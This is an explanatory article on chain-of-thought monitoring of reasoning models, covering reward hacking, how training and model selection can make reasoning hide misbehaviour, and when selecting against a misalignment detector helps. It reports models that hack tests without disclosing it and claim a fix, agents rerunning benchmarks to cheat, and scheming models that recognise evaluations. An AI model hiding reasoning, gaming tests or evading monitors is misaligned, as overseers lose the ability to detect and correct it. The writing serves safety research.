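# Chain-of-thought monitoring and indirect pressure on oversight signals

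## Chain-of-thought monitoring and the ways training can press on it

A reasoning model is a language model trained through reinforcement learning to write out a long stretch of working, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. The chain of thought can run to thousands of words, mostly in ordinary language, and some developers show users only a summary.

Developers monitor the full text of the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. If a model is about to cheat on a task or deceive a user, the text often contains the plan, and a second model can read it and flag it. A known weakness of this practice is that training that punishes incriminating text can remove the text and leave the behaviour. The effects of indirect pressure are much less clear. For example, an engineer may fix whatever the monitor flagged, or a company may discard a training run that looks bad or release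 the model whose reasoning looks cleanest.

### What outcome-based training grades

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times. Each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the final result.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes such a run in unusual detail. The company gave a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero problems in mathematics, coding and logic. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. A rule-based program rewarded answers that matched the known solution or code that passed a set of tests. The model earned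 a second reward for putting the tags in place. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Over the run, the model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) sets out the arithmetic in simplified form. Each response $y_i$ to a question $q$ consists of a chain of thought $c_i$ and an answer $a_i$. The reward $R(y_i)$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever the quality of the reasoning. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of its group:

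$$\hat{A}(y_i) = \frac{R(y_i) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If 4 of 16 responses are right, then $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ about 0.43, so each right response gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update to the model's weights $\theta$ follows the direction

$$\sum_i \hat{A}(y_i)\,\nabla_\theta \big[\log \pi_\theta(c_i \mid q) + \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid q, c_i)\big]$$

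where $\pi_\theta(c_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model writes that chain of thought and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid q, c_i)$ is the probability that it then gives that answer. The same factor $\hat{A}(y_i)$ multiplies both terms. So the reasoning goes ungraded, but the update still changes it. Whatever text came before a right answer becomes more likely, sound or not.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a model can find incorrect solutions that pass an automatic check, for instance by exploiting weak test cases. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing what the developer intended. Scoring by a learned model tends to be more vulnerable to it. Guo and colleagues did not use such scorers for their reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

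*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives models a coding task that has no honest solution, so any run that passes all the tests must contain a hack. In one sample, the model considers a trick in its chain of thought and writes that tampering with the program's clock "is arguably cheating". In another, the model hacks the tests without mentioning anything improper in its chain of thought, and tells the user that it has made the fix.

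When training rewards only the outcome, a hack that passes the tests scores 1 whether or not the model admits to it in its chain of thought. If describing the hack helps the model carry it out, training makes such descriptions more common. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) makes both points and describes the chain of thought as a "private space" that training does not punish. By contrast, when older chatbots wrote out their steps at a user's request, those steps were part of the reply and had to look as helpful and harmless as the rest of it.

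### Monitors and monitorability

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated reader, usually another language model, that flags suspicious reasoning. It may also read the monitored model's actions and final answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with signatories from most of the leading laboratories, says a developer could then block the flagged response, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review.

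How well chain-of-thought monitoring works depends on both the model and the monitor. Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a given property of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from what it is shown. In their example, a model that reasons openly in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that knows no French, even though the reasoning contains all the information. They score monitorability by multiplying the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it correctly passes. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

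The definition concerns only whether the text reveals the property that the monitor is meant to detect. It does not require the chain of thought to be a complete or faithful record of the model's internal computation, and no one can yet check whether it is.

### Reasoning a model must write and reasoning it tends to write

Korbak and colleagues give two separate reasons why the text might give misbehaviour away, and the two hold up very differently under pressure.

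One reason is that models have to write out some of their reasoning on hard tasks. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of computation can follow one another before the model has to write something. A longer sequence of dependent steps must go through the written text, which serves as working memory. If a harmful plan is hard enough, some of the reasoning behind it has to appear in that text, and by default it appears in language people can read, because models learn from human writing.

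The other is propensity, the model's habit of writing down its thoughts even on easy tasks it could do without them. A monitor can use this text for as long as the habit lasts. Korbak and colleagues say nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far depends on necessity and how much on propensity, and they warn that new incentives could override the habit.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, relies on the same distinction. It measures monitorability only on hard problems that the model solved, because the chain of thought on an easy problem may be a rationalisation written after the model has in effect settled on its answer. A more recent observation, from the blogger thezvi's summary of Google's safety report in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is consistent with this. According to the summary, Gemini 4 Argon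 writes readable reasoning by default and can often defeat a monitor when it has a motive to, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

Necessity protects less than it seems to, however. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, point out that a model may need its chain of thought to reach an answer without needing it for the particular thing that the monitor cares about. They separate four levels:

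- At level 0 the model may not need the text at all.
- At level 1 it needs the text to reach the answer, but the monitored factor can slip in separately. A model might convert a patient's laboratory values step by step and then take account of the patient's age in a single unwritten step.
- At level 2 the factor cannot be separated from the written working, though it may only tilt that working slightly.
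- At level 3 the model has to spend a long unbroken run of steps mainly on the factor itself.

To test level 1, the researchers used diagnosis questions that the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a chain of thought. They compared its accuracy with and without a particular fact about the patient. For example, if the model is right 50% of the time when told the patient's sex and 40% of the time otherwise, that fact influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers it gave when told. By this measure, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on one medical task and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but this influence almost never appeared in the chains of thought. The researchers found failures at levels 0, 1 and 2. They expect level 3 to be monitorable when the sequence of steps is long enough, provided that nobody has trained directly on the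 chain of thought, that the model has little control over what it writes there, and that the text stays legible.

These were harmless diagnosis tasks, and a patient's sex is subtler than a plan to cheat. But much reward hacking plausibly sits at the lower levels. A programming problem may take pages of reasoning, while deciding to hard-code the expected output takes one short step, which the model could take without writing it down. Monitors that catch such cheating are probably relying on the model's habit of writing these steps down, which training can change.

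### Routes of pressure, from direct to indirect

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), citing earlier work, reports that penalising a model for reasoning that a monitor flags can produce obfuscated reward hacking, in which the model keeps hacking but its chain of thought no longer reveals it. This pressure is direct because the reward depends on the content of the chain of thought. Indirect pressure is anything else that favours cleaner-looking reasoning.

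A reward can put direct pressure on the chain of thought even if it doesn't include a monitor. DeepSeek trained R1 with a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language, because its earlier model, R1-Zero, had mixed English and Chinese. It also added a safety score based on the whole response, including the reasoning. Developers sometimes apply such pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. Some rewards of this type are more harmful than others, and *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* sorts them by whether they conflict with the reasoning that the task needs. In its example, a model that has to keep track of coin flips under a length penalty starts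 using abbreviations that a reader can't interpret with confidence.

A reward based only on the output can still affect the chain of thought indirectly. Suppose a grader penalizes final messages that mention cheating. These messages mostly follow chains of thought that discuss cheating, and because the update acts on the whole response, it makes those chains of thought rarer too. The same weights also produce both parts, so a model that learns not to mention cheating in its answers can carry that habit into its reasoning. The *Roadmap* calls both mechanisms feedback spillover and notes that the model may continue to cheat. DeepSeek based R1's helpfulness score on only the final summary to interfere less with the reasoning, which removes the direct pressure but leaves spillover possible.

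Korbak and colleagues raise the possibility that human raters could also put indirect pressure on the chain of thought. Suppose a rater sees two equally good answers along with the reasoning behind each, and rejects one because its reasoning considers fudging a figure. Developers use thousands of such choices to train a reward model, which then scores answers without ever reading a chain of thought. The rater's distaste would presumably affect the reasoning only through whatever features of the answers correlated with it, so the effect could be faint.

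Training on text from earlier models can also pass on their habits of reasoning. After its first round of reinforcement learning on R1, DeepSeek generated many responses, kept those that met its criteria and trained the model to imitate them. Developers can similarly use an old model's chains of thought to start off a new model's reasoning. If the old model had learned to leave things out, the new one could partly inherit the omission even if nobody ever penalised the new model's reasoning, a risk described in the Redwood article.

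Fixing the problems a monitor finds can also put pressure on the chain of thought. Suppose a monitor flags runs in which a model hard-codes the answers to a test, so engineers rewrite the test and restart training. The fix closes that loophole for every model, whether or not its reasoning mentions the exploit. But if a model exploits a loophole without mentioning it, the engineers don't learn of it. The loophole stays open in the next run and continues to earn reward, which reinforces reasoning that leaves the exploit out. Korbak and colleagues call this "evolutionary pressure" across training runs.

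Model selection is the least direct form of pressure. The developer chooses among saved copies of a model from different points in training (checkpoints), whole training runs, or training methods. Suppose a monitor flags 3% of one candidate's runs and 1% of another's, and the company releases the second. That model may misbehave less, but it may also have a lower disclosure rate, the share of its actual misbehaviour that its chain of thought reveals. The effect of selection depends on the criterion. Korbak and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability declines during training, which favours informative reasoning rather than reasoning that looks innocent.

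These routes differ greatly in scale. R1-Zero's training scored 512 responses at each of 10,400 steps, more than five million in all, and each score contributed to a change in the weights. A company choosing between two checkpoints makes one decision and changes no weights. Yet both processes can favour a model that discloses less in its reasoning. Does the danger come from gradient updates, which adjust the weights step by step towards whatever scores well, or from any process that favours clean-looking reasoning?

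## The 2025 position paper's argument about indirect pressure

Korbak and colleagues treat both as possible dangers. Their position paper came out in July 2025, with a revised version that December. Its roughly forty authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Others work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and at independent groups such as Apollo Research, METR and Redwood Research. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is also an author, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper. This support from researchers at rival companies shows how widely the worry is shared, but it isn't evidence of how large the effect is.

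Korbak (2025), in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, goes through the paper's four threats to monitorability:

- Long reinforcement learning may pull the reasoning away from legible English. Models already use some words in odd ways.
- Developers may train the chain of thought to look nice, which is direct pressure.
- Developers may put pressure on it indirectly.
- The field may leave the transformer for designs that do more of their reasoning in internal numerical states, which a monitor can't read.

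Korbak thinks the change of architecture is probably the most worrying, and says in the talk only that it is unclear how much indirect pressure hampers monitoring at scale. Guan and colleagues also list indirect pressure among their reasons to expect monitorability to fall.

### How rewards on answers could reach the reasoning

The paper's paragraph on indirect pressure begins with feedback spillover through shared weights. Its example is training that makes final answers look good to a preference model, a network that predicts which answers people will like. Korbak and colleagues write that this could put some pressure on the reasoning, to the extent that the reasoning and the answers share weights. Experiments in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* later showed that this spillover can occur.

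People discussing the paper online disagreed about how much indirect pressure already affects models' reasoning. One commenter argued that current models' reasoning is under much the same pressures as any other output, and that the paper understated a large effect. Gemini will reason in emoji on request, and Claude will reason in Spanish about a question in English, or reason its way to a wrong answer if the user asks. If training rewarded reasoning only for reaching the right answer, a user's instructions should have little effect on it.

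Another participant suggested instead that this obedience may be left over from an earlier stage of training, since most reasoning models learn to follow instructions from examples before reinforcement learning starts. The participant had asked two DeepSeek models to write the word "think" 20 times and then answer "Done", with no other reasoning. The ordinary chatbot did this easily, while R1 was likely to reason for more than a minute. This suggests that outcome-based training pushes reasoning away from normal assistant behaviour, though one prompt on one company's models is weak evidence.

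The commenter also objected more broadly that nothing in training rewards a chain of thought for accurately describing the model's thinking. One of the paper's authors replied that nothing rewards it for good grammar either, yet reasoning models mostly write grammatically by default, so a property can be present without being rewarded. The commenter answered that developers do train final outputs to be grammatical, and that this carries over to the reasoning. If this is right, it is a problem for monitoring, because training final outputs to sound harmless could make the reasoning sound harmless too.

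The paper's next case, in which human raters see the reasoning alongside the answers they compare, also depends on spillover. The raters' dislike of some reasoning can affect the preference model only through the answers. For that dislike to affect the reasoning, the effects of training on the model's scores must spill over from the answers to the reasoning. This indirect pressure therefore matters only where spillover does, and a developer can prevent it by not showing raters the reasoning.

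### Patching what the monitor finds

The remaining case is the "evolutionary pressure" that could build across training runs when engineers use a monitor to find and patch reward hacks. Suppose a set of training tasks contains 20 loopholes, and a model exploits all of them equally often. Its reasoning describes the exploit for 15 of them but not for the other 5. The engineers read the flagged runs and close the 15. If the next model has the same habits, it can exploit only the remaining 5, and the monitor flags nothing. The disclosure rate on these tasks has fallen from 75% to zero, although the new model is no more likely to omit any given exploit from its reasoning.

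Three quarters of the loopholes are gone, which is good. But a clean report from the monitor is now weaker evidence that the model isn't hacking, because it mostly reflects which loopholes the engineers were able to find. They would need another way to look for hacks to notice the 5 that remain.

Models can become more secretive across training runs only if something carries over from one run to the next. Unfixed loopholes may carry over, since they continue to reward hacks that the model doesn't mention in its chain of thought. Engineers might also keep the training recipe that produced the fewest flags, or start the new model's training on text from the old one. If they did neither, and found the last 5 loopholes by other means, there would be little left to make later models more secretive.

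Korbak and colleagues do not measure the pressure from shared weights, raters or patching. Patching would by default apply far less pressure than a penalty in the training objective, because engineers make only a handful of decisions between runs. The case against penalising flagged reasoning is therefore weaker when applied to patching. Nobody knows how much weaker, but experiments could measure the difference.

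*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, by Julian Schulz, is less hedged. Schulz argues that using a monitor creates selection pressure for misaligned behaviour that evades it, even if nobody trains against the monitor. Besides patching, Schulz lists letting monitoring results guide the choice of training methods and architectures, and suppressing outputs because of what the monitor found, as practices that create this pressure.

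Schulz gives no measurement either, and the claim about suppressing outputs seems too strong. If a company blocks flagged responses after release, less misbehaviour gets through in total, though the monitor missed all of what does. Blocking a response also doesn't change the model. It is selection in the sense that matters here only if it affects later development, for example if the company trains its next model on the responses that passed.

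Schulz's point about training methods is harder to dismiss, because it sits close to something that Korbak and colleagues recommend.

### Informative reasoning and innocent-looking reasoning

Korbak and colleagues want developers to use monitorability scores in decisions about training and deployment, such as by returning to an earlier checkpoint if the scores fall. In the talk, Korbak calls this "robustly good" and sees no significant downside. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, extends the advice to algorithms, data and architectures in its *Issue Brief* (2026). A developer might, for example, reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The brief also advises developers not to train reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal.

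Whether this is the selection that the paper warns about depends on what the score favours. Suppose two checkpoints each cheat on 10% of test tasks. The first checkpoint's reasoning reveals the cheating in 80% of those cases and the second's in 20%, and the monitor never flags an honest run. The monitor then flags 8% of the first checkpoint's runs and 2% of the second's, so a developer who wants innocent-looking reasoning keeps the second. The monitorability score that Guan and colleagues use is 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so a developer who selects for a high score keeps the first.

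Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make the idea of informative reasoning exact. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the chain of thought, $O$ the output and $Y$ the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether the output cheats. The conditional mutual information $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ is the amount that reading $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows the prompt. The uplift $\delta$ is how much more accurate the best possible monitor becomes when it can read the chain of thought as well as the prompt. The researchers prove that

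$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$$

If a model's reasoning looks equally innocent whether or not it cheats, the mutual information between the reasoning and the cheating is zero, and reading the reasoning doesn't help even a perfect monitor detect cheating. The same is true if the reasoning expresses worry about cheating on every task.

They also consider a reward of +1 when a fixed monitor reaches the correct verdict from the chain of thought and −1 when it doesn't. For an honest run, this works like a reward for not being flagged. For a run that cheats, the two are exactly opposed. Open cheating earns +1 because the monitor gets it right, and hidden cheating earns −1. (The reward for the task itself still has to discourage the cheating.)

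That reward requires someone to know which runs really cheated. The researchers' main proposal avoids this by rewarding reasoning that helps predict the model's own output. For each prompt $x_i$ the model writes 16 chains of thought, and the score for output $o_i$ with chain of thought $z_i$ is

$$\hat{I}_i = \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid z_i, x_i) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi_\theta(o_i \mid z_k, x_i)$$

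The first term is the log-probability of the output after its own chain of thought, and the second is the log of its average probability after all 16 chains. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 on average, the score is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If the output is equally probable after all 16, the score is 0.

However, reasoning can help predict the output without exposing the cheating. The researchers show that the information the reasoning carries about the output is the sum of what it reveals about $Y$ and what it reveals about the rest of the output once $Y$ is known. The reward depends on the total, which can grow without the reasoning revealing anything more about $Y$. For example, a chain of thought could specify every function name in a program, and so score well, without revealing whether the program cheats the tests.

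The method still did well in the researchers' experiment. They trained a small Qwen model on hard mathematics problems with a checker that accepted any negative number, and rewarded it for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. The model learned to put genuine-looking reasoning in front of a hacked answer. When the researchers added the mutual-information reward, the model hacked less and its reasoning was more transparent. The content of the chain of thought affected the reward in both cases, so whether pressure on reasoning is harmful depends on what it favours.

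This largely removes the conflict between the paper's warning and its advice. It doesn't fully support Korbak's view that the advice has no significant downside, because a developer still has to measure informativeness. The surest way is to use tests that establish whether the model cheated without relying on its reasoning. If the developer counts only the cheating that the monitor flagged, they will miss cheating that doesn't show in the reasoning, and the model whose reasoning leaves out the most can get an excellent score.

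Emmons and colleagues offer an easier method, which is to prompt a capable language model to grade the chain of thought on legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Neither grade depends on whether the reasoning sounds nice. But a fluent rationalisation could plausibly score well on both, so the grades are better for detecting decline than for proving openness.

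A monitorability score also isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. If one checkpoint cheats on 10% of tasks and reveals 80% of that cheating, 2% of its runs contain hidden cheating. A second checkpoint that cheats on 1% of tasks and reveals none of it has a far worse score, but only 1% of its runs contain hidden cheating. Schulz's concern applies most clearly when a company looks only at how much the monitor found, which is also the easiest data to get because any company running a monitor already has it.

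### Showing the reasoning and supervising it

Korbak and colleagues do not recommend that companies show users the full chain of thought. Customers and journalists would read the text as something the company had published, so an embarrassing passage would give the company a reason to train such passages away. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't recommend disclosure either, because it wants developers to be free of outside pressure to "sanitize" the reasoning. It prefers that they publish the results of monitorability tests where appropriate, though outsiders couldn't check those results against the text. In the online discussion, one participant doubted that the pressure would be strong, since a company can have a small model write a tidy summary for users and leave the original alone.

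Korbak and colleagues also don't say that developers must never train on the reasoning. Process supervision is training that grades the steps of a model's reasoning, either along with its result or instead of it. They find it "plausible, though far from clear" that some forms of process supervision could make models substantially better aligned. A commitment to preserve today's chains of thought no matter what could rule those forms out. The Frontier Model Forum likewise allows that process supervision may prove to be the right approach even if it makes reasoning harder to monitor.

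This would have seemed less of a concession in 2022 and 2023, when researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI were presenting process supervision as the safer choice because it rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse. One commenter argued that developers went ahead with outcome-based training once it worked better, and would drop a ban on optimising the chain of thought just as quickly if breaking it became useful enough. The commenter therefore thought a safety strategy should not be built around such a ban, and that the paper was wise to ask developers to weigh the harm to monitorability instead. Others who had been at the laboratories replied that there had never been much consensus against outcome-based training.

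Another participant said a ban might come under strain as examples of models scheming in their reasoning accumulate. In this scenario, a company notices that penalising bad thoughts during training lowers the rate of bad behaviour it sees after release. This gives it commercial and public-relations reasons to penalise them, even if the practice leads to disaster in the long run. One reply to the sceptics was that a ban can be worth defending even if developers eventually break it, because the delay gives safety researchers more time.

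## Choosing a model by a test compared with training on the test

A developer can add a monitor's verdict to the reward, or keep the monitor out of training and start again with a different method if it finds too much misbehavior in the finished model. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott (2025) uses a small probability model to argue that the second approach differs in kind from the first.

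### Testing until a model passes

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers want and doesn't deceive them. A model trained on a random idea from the list has a 10% chance of being aligned. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. They train a model on a random idea and test it. If the model fails, they throw it away and draw another idea.

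Out of 1,000 models trained this way, about 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned. Writing $A$ for "aligned" and $T$ for "passes the test", Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

$$P(A \mid T) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.18} = 0.5$$

The denominator is the share of models that pass, 18%, so the developer has to train about 5.6 models, on average, to get one they can accept.

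Suppose the developer instead trains the model with a penalty for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to game: for any misaligned model that fails, a tiny change to the weights would produce a model that is just as misaligned but passes. Training can then avoid the penalty by making that change. All 1,000 models pass, but only 100 are aligned, so the chance of alignment is still 10%. MacDermott presents the 50% as a mathematical result and the 10% as only the likely outcome, because nobody can be sure what path training will take once the penalty is added.

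He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers in the street until one can translate a sentence into French, and that person probably speaks the language. Bob uses the same test but announces the prize and the sentence on a poster, so candidates can prepare, and the first passer-by looks up the translation.

Training on the test may well teach a model to hide its misbehaviour rather than stop it. Apollo Research's *Science of scheming* points out that misbehaviour which helps with a task and escapes the overseer earns the reward without the penalty. When cheating helps, hidden cheating scores better than honest work, so training on the test could even push the aligned share below 10%.

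The easy-to-game assumption probably fits a chain-of-thought monitor best when the misbehaviour takes only a short reasoning step that the model doesn't need to write down. If the model has to reason through the misbehaviour in text, there may be no nearby model that does the same thing with an innocent-looking chain of thought.

Training on the test could also work. Of the 1,000 models, 810 are misaligned and fail. Suppose the penalty reforms a share $g$ of these and teaches the rest to pass while still misaligned. The aligned share is then $0.1 + 0.81g$. When $g$ is about 0.49, this equals the 50% that resampling achieves, so training does better than resampling if it reforms at least half of the misaligned models that fail.

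*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises an experiment by FAR.AI, a safety research group, that found both outcomes. The researchers trained models on conversations in which raters preferred lies they hadn't noticed, and used a lie detector that read the model's internal activations to help label the data. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning taught the model to evade it, and the model lied more than 85% of the time. When the detector caught more than about 80%, or when training held the model close to its honest starting point, the model lied less than 25% of the time. The 10% figure therefore applies to weak tests under strong optimisation, not to every way of training on a test.

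MacDermott's numbers for the test are also generous, as he concedes. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the probability that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. He was arguing against the narrower claim that a developer who detects misalignment can only halt AI development or train against the detector.

MacDermott adds that a few decent, independent tests could be as good as one very good test. Seven independent tests with a ratio of 2:1 would raise those odds to 128:99, or 56%. But if aligned models pass each test 90% of the time and misaligned models 45%, fewer than 1% of models pass all seven, and the developer needs about 118 runs to find one that does. The tests would also have to be independent, and seven monitors that read the same chain of thought are not, because they will all miss whatever the model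 left out of it.

### Candidates that share their faults

The 50% result requires each new idea to have a 10% chance of working, regardless of whether earlier ideas worked. A commenter on MacDermott's post thought this unrealistic because alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do.

In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If a developer keeps trying ideas until a model passes the test, one eventually will, but it will be aligned only if the ideas work. The chance that it is aligned is therefore 10%, the same as for training on an easily gamed test.

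Some of the benefit remains in a milder case. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of the ideas work or that none do, so the average is still 10%. Of the models that pass, 69% are aligned in the first case and none are in the second. Resampling until a model passes therefore yields an aligned model about 35% of the time overall.

In this example, the number of earlier failures also matters. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. If ten models fail first, the developer should suspect that none of the ideas work, and an eleventh that passes the same test has only about a 19% chance of being aligned.

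MacDermott agreed that selection helps only where some ideas work and others don't, but doubted that every idea would work even if alignment is easy, so testing would still be useful in that case. That seems right for a choice between very different training methods. It is much less reassuring for a company choosing between two checkpoints of the same run, or between runs that differ in a few settings, because those candidates share data, tasks and designers, and are likely to share faults.

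### Searching with the test's results

MacDermott's developer also draws each idea at random and learns nothing from the failures. Real developers look at which methods scored well and try something similar, and they usually want the highest possible score, not just a pass. MacDermott acknowledges this but argues that machine-learning researchers routinely compare versions of a model on a validation set, data they have kept out of training, and that overfitting to it is a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to the training data.

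Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), ran searches of this kind on a large scale. They had AI agents propose methods for fixing a fault in a small language model, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a document. For each method, the agents trained the model for about 30 minutes, then used its scores on safety benchmarks to choose the next method. The agents never saw the test questions and could not train on benchmark data, so the benchmarks affected the result only through the agents' choice of method.

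Giving the agents a single benchmark to work on was enough to make it an unreliable measure. On one benchmark for hidden instructions, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same fault, and on a third the model got worse (−11.9%). The researchers then gave each of three teams a different benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. The teams trained and scored 453 methods in total. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but almost none of the improvement carried over to the others.

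The results were much better when the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once and scored zero if they failed to improve on even one. For all ten faults, the top method then also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never been scored on. So a search can overfit to a test without using any gradient from it, but overfitting to a varied set of tests is harder.

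Aiming for the top score added little over a score near the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues took methods from different places on the deception leaderboard and ran a separate audit of the resulting models, scoring their worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. A method near the bottom scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For hidden instructions, too, most of the gain came by the middle of the leaderboard. The evidence is thin, with only four methods tested for each of the two faults, but it favours MacDermott's version of selection, in which a model only has to clear a threshold.

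Picking the highest score also rewards luck. The researchers caught the agents trying to cheat 39 times, and in 26 of these cases the agents reran the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Repeated attempts could greatly weaken MacDermott's test. If the 10% of misaligned models that pass do so by chance, and the developer allows each model seven attempts, 52% of misaligned models will pass at least once. Nearly all aligned models will pass as well, and the chance that an accepted model is aligned drops from 50% to about 18%.

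None of these benchmarks was a chain-of-thought monitor, and the main experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters. But a company that chooses its training recipe by how often one monitor flags the resulting models is doing what the single-benchmark teams did, though with far fewer attempts.

### A test that the model recognises

A third assumption is that the test stays equally good, so that 10% of misaligned models pass both this year and next year. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes the kind of model that would make this assumption false. A scheming model behaves as its developers intend when it believes it is in training or under evaluation, and pursues its own goals when it believes it isn't. Such a model looks more aligned in tests as it gets better at scheming.

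Models often notice when they are being tested. According to the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, showed awareness of being evaluated in 54–80% of cases. The talk also describes training that cut scheming in two OpenAI models about thirtyfold. The models' awareness of their situation rose during the same training, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was real.

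A model can recognise a test without cheating on it, so these percentages don't directly measure how many misaligned models would pass. But if recognition raised the share of misaligned models that pass from 10% to 60%, the chance that an accepted model is aligned would fall from 50% to 14%, even though nobody had trained on the test or changed it. At 90%, the developer would learn nothing from the test.

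### When training improves the odds

A published reply to MacDermott accepts his arithmetic but objects that he lets training change only one of the two quantities that matter. For any training method $r$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid T, r)}{P(\neg A \mid T, r)} = \frac{P(T \mid A, r)}{P(T \mid \neg A, r)} \times \frac{P(A \mid r)}{P(\neg A \mid r)}$$

The left side is the odds that a model which passes is aligned. The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is an aligned model's chance of passing divided by a misaligned model's. The second is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the test. When MacDermott's developer resamples, the odds after a pass are $9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 1$, so the model has a 50% chance of being aligned. When they train on the test, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the prior odds stay at $\tfrac{1}{9}$, so the chance is 10%.

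But training on a sign of alignment is meant to raise the prior odds. If it raised them to 1 and weakened the likelihood ratio to 1.5, a model that passed would have a 60% chance of being aligned. The developer would then be better off than with resampling, even though the test would be much less informative.

The reply suggests that this is most likely early in training, if a model's values become fixed as training goes on. Penalising a weak model for a bad answer might change what it values, whereas a strong model whose values have already formed might only learn to fake the answer. The same reasoning also favours testing early, because a weak model is less able to fool the test. How and when language models' values become fixed is largely conjecture, so the argument shows that training on a test can help, but not how often.

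The likelihood ratio can also fall below 1, in which case choosing models by the test does harm. The reply's example is a test that rewards models for confessing to fewer mistakes. A mostly aligned model with small faults admits them and fails, while a misaligned model admits nothing and passes. A chain-of-thought monitor could fail in the same way if the better-behaved models are the ones that write down their temptations, which is one reason a low flagged rate is ambiguous.

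Another objection is that MacDermott's developer can discard as many models as it needs to, while an organisation that spends billions of dollars on a run might accept only a few failures. If the organisation can afford two runs and releases the second whatever the test shows, the released model has a 17% chance of being aligned. With six runs the chance is 35%, and it reaches 50% only with an unlimited budget.

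The reply therefore recommends using good tests on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas are bad, instead of trying ideas blindly until one passes. This makes better use of the failures, but the single-benchmark searches show a possible downside. As the developer learns more from a test, passing it becomes weaker evidence, so the final model needs a different test.

### Schemers the monitor can't see

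These calculations all treat misaligned models as one group. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* divides them by whether the monitor can detect them. Let $A$ now be the probability that training produces an aligned model, $W$ the probability that it produces a schemer that the monitor detects at least some of the time, and $S$ the probability that it produces a schemer that evades the monitor. These are the only possibilities, so $A + W + S = 1$.

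Suppose first that training against the monitor removes the detectable schemers and does nothing else. The aligned models and the undetectable schemers then share out all the probability in their original proportions, and the new probability of an undetectable schemer is

$$S' = \frac{S}{A + S}$$

This is larger than $S$ whenever there were any detectable schemers to remove. The probability of an aligned model rises by the same factor.

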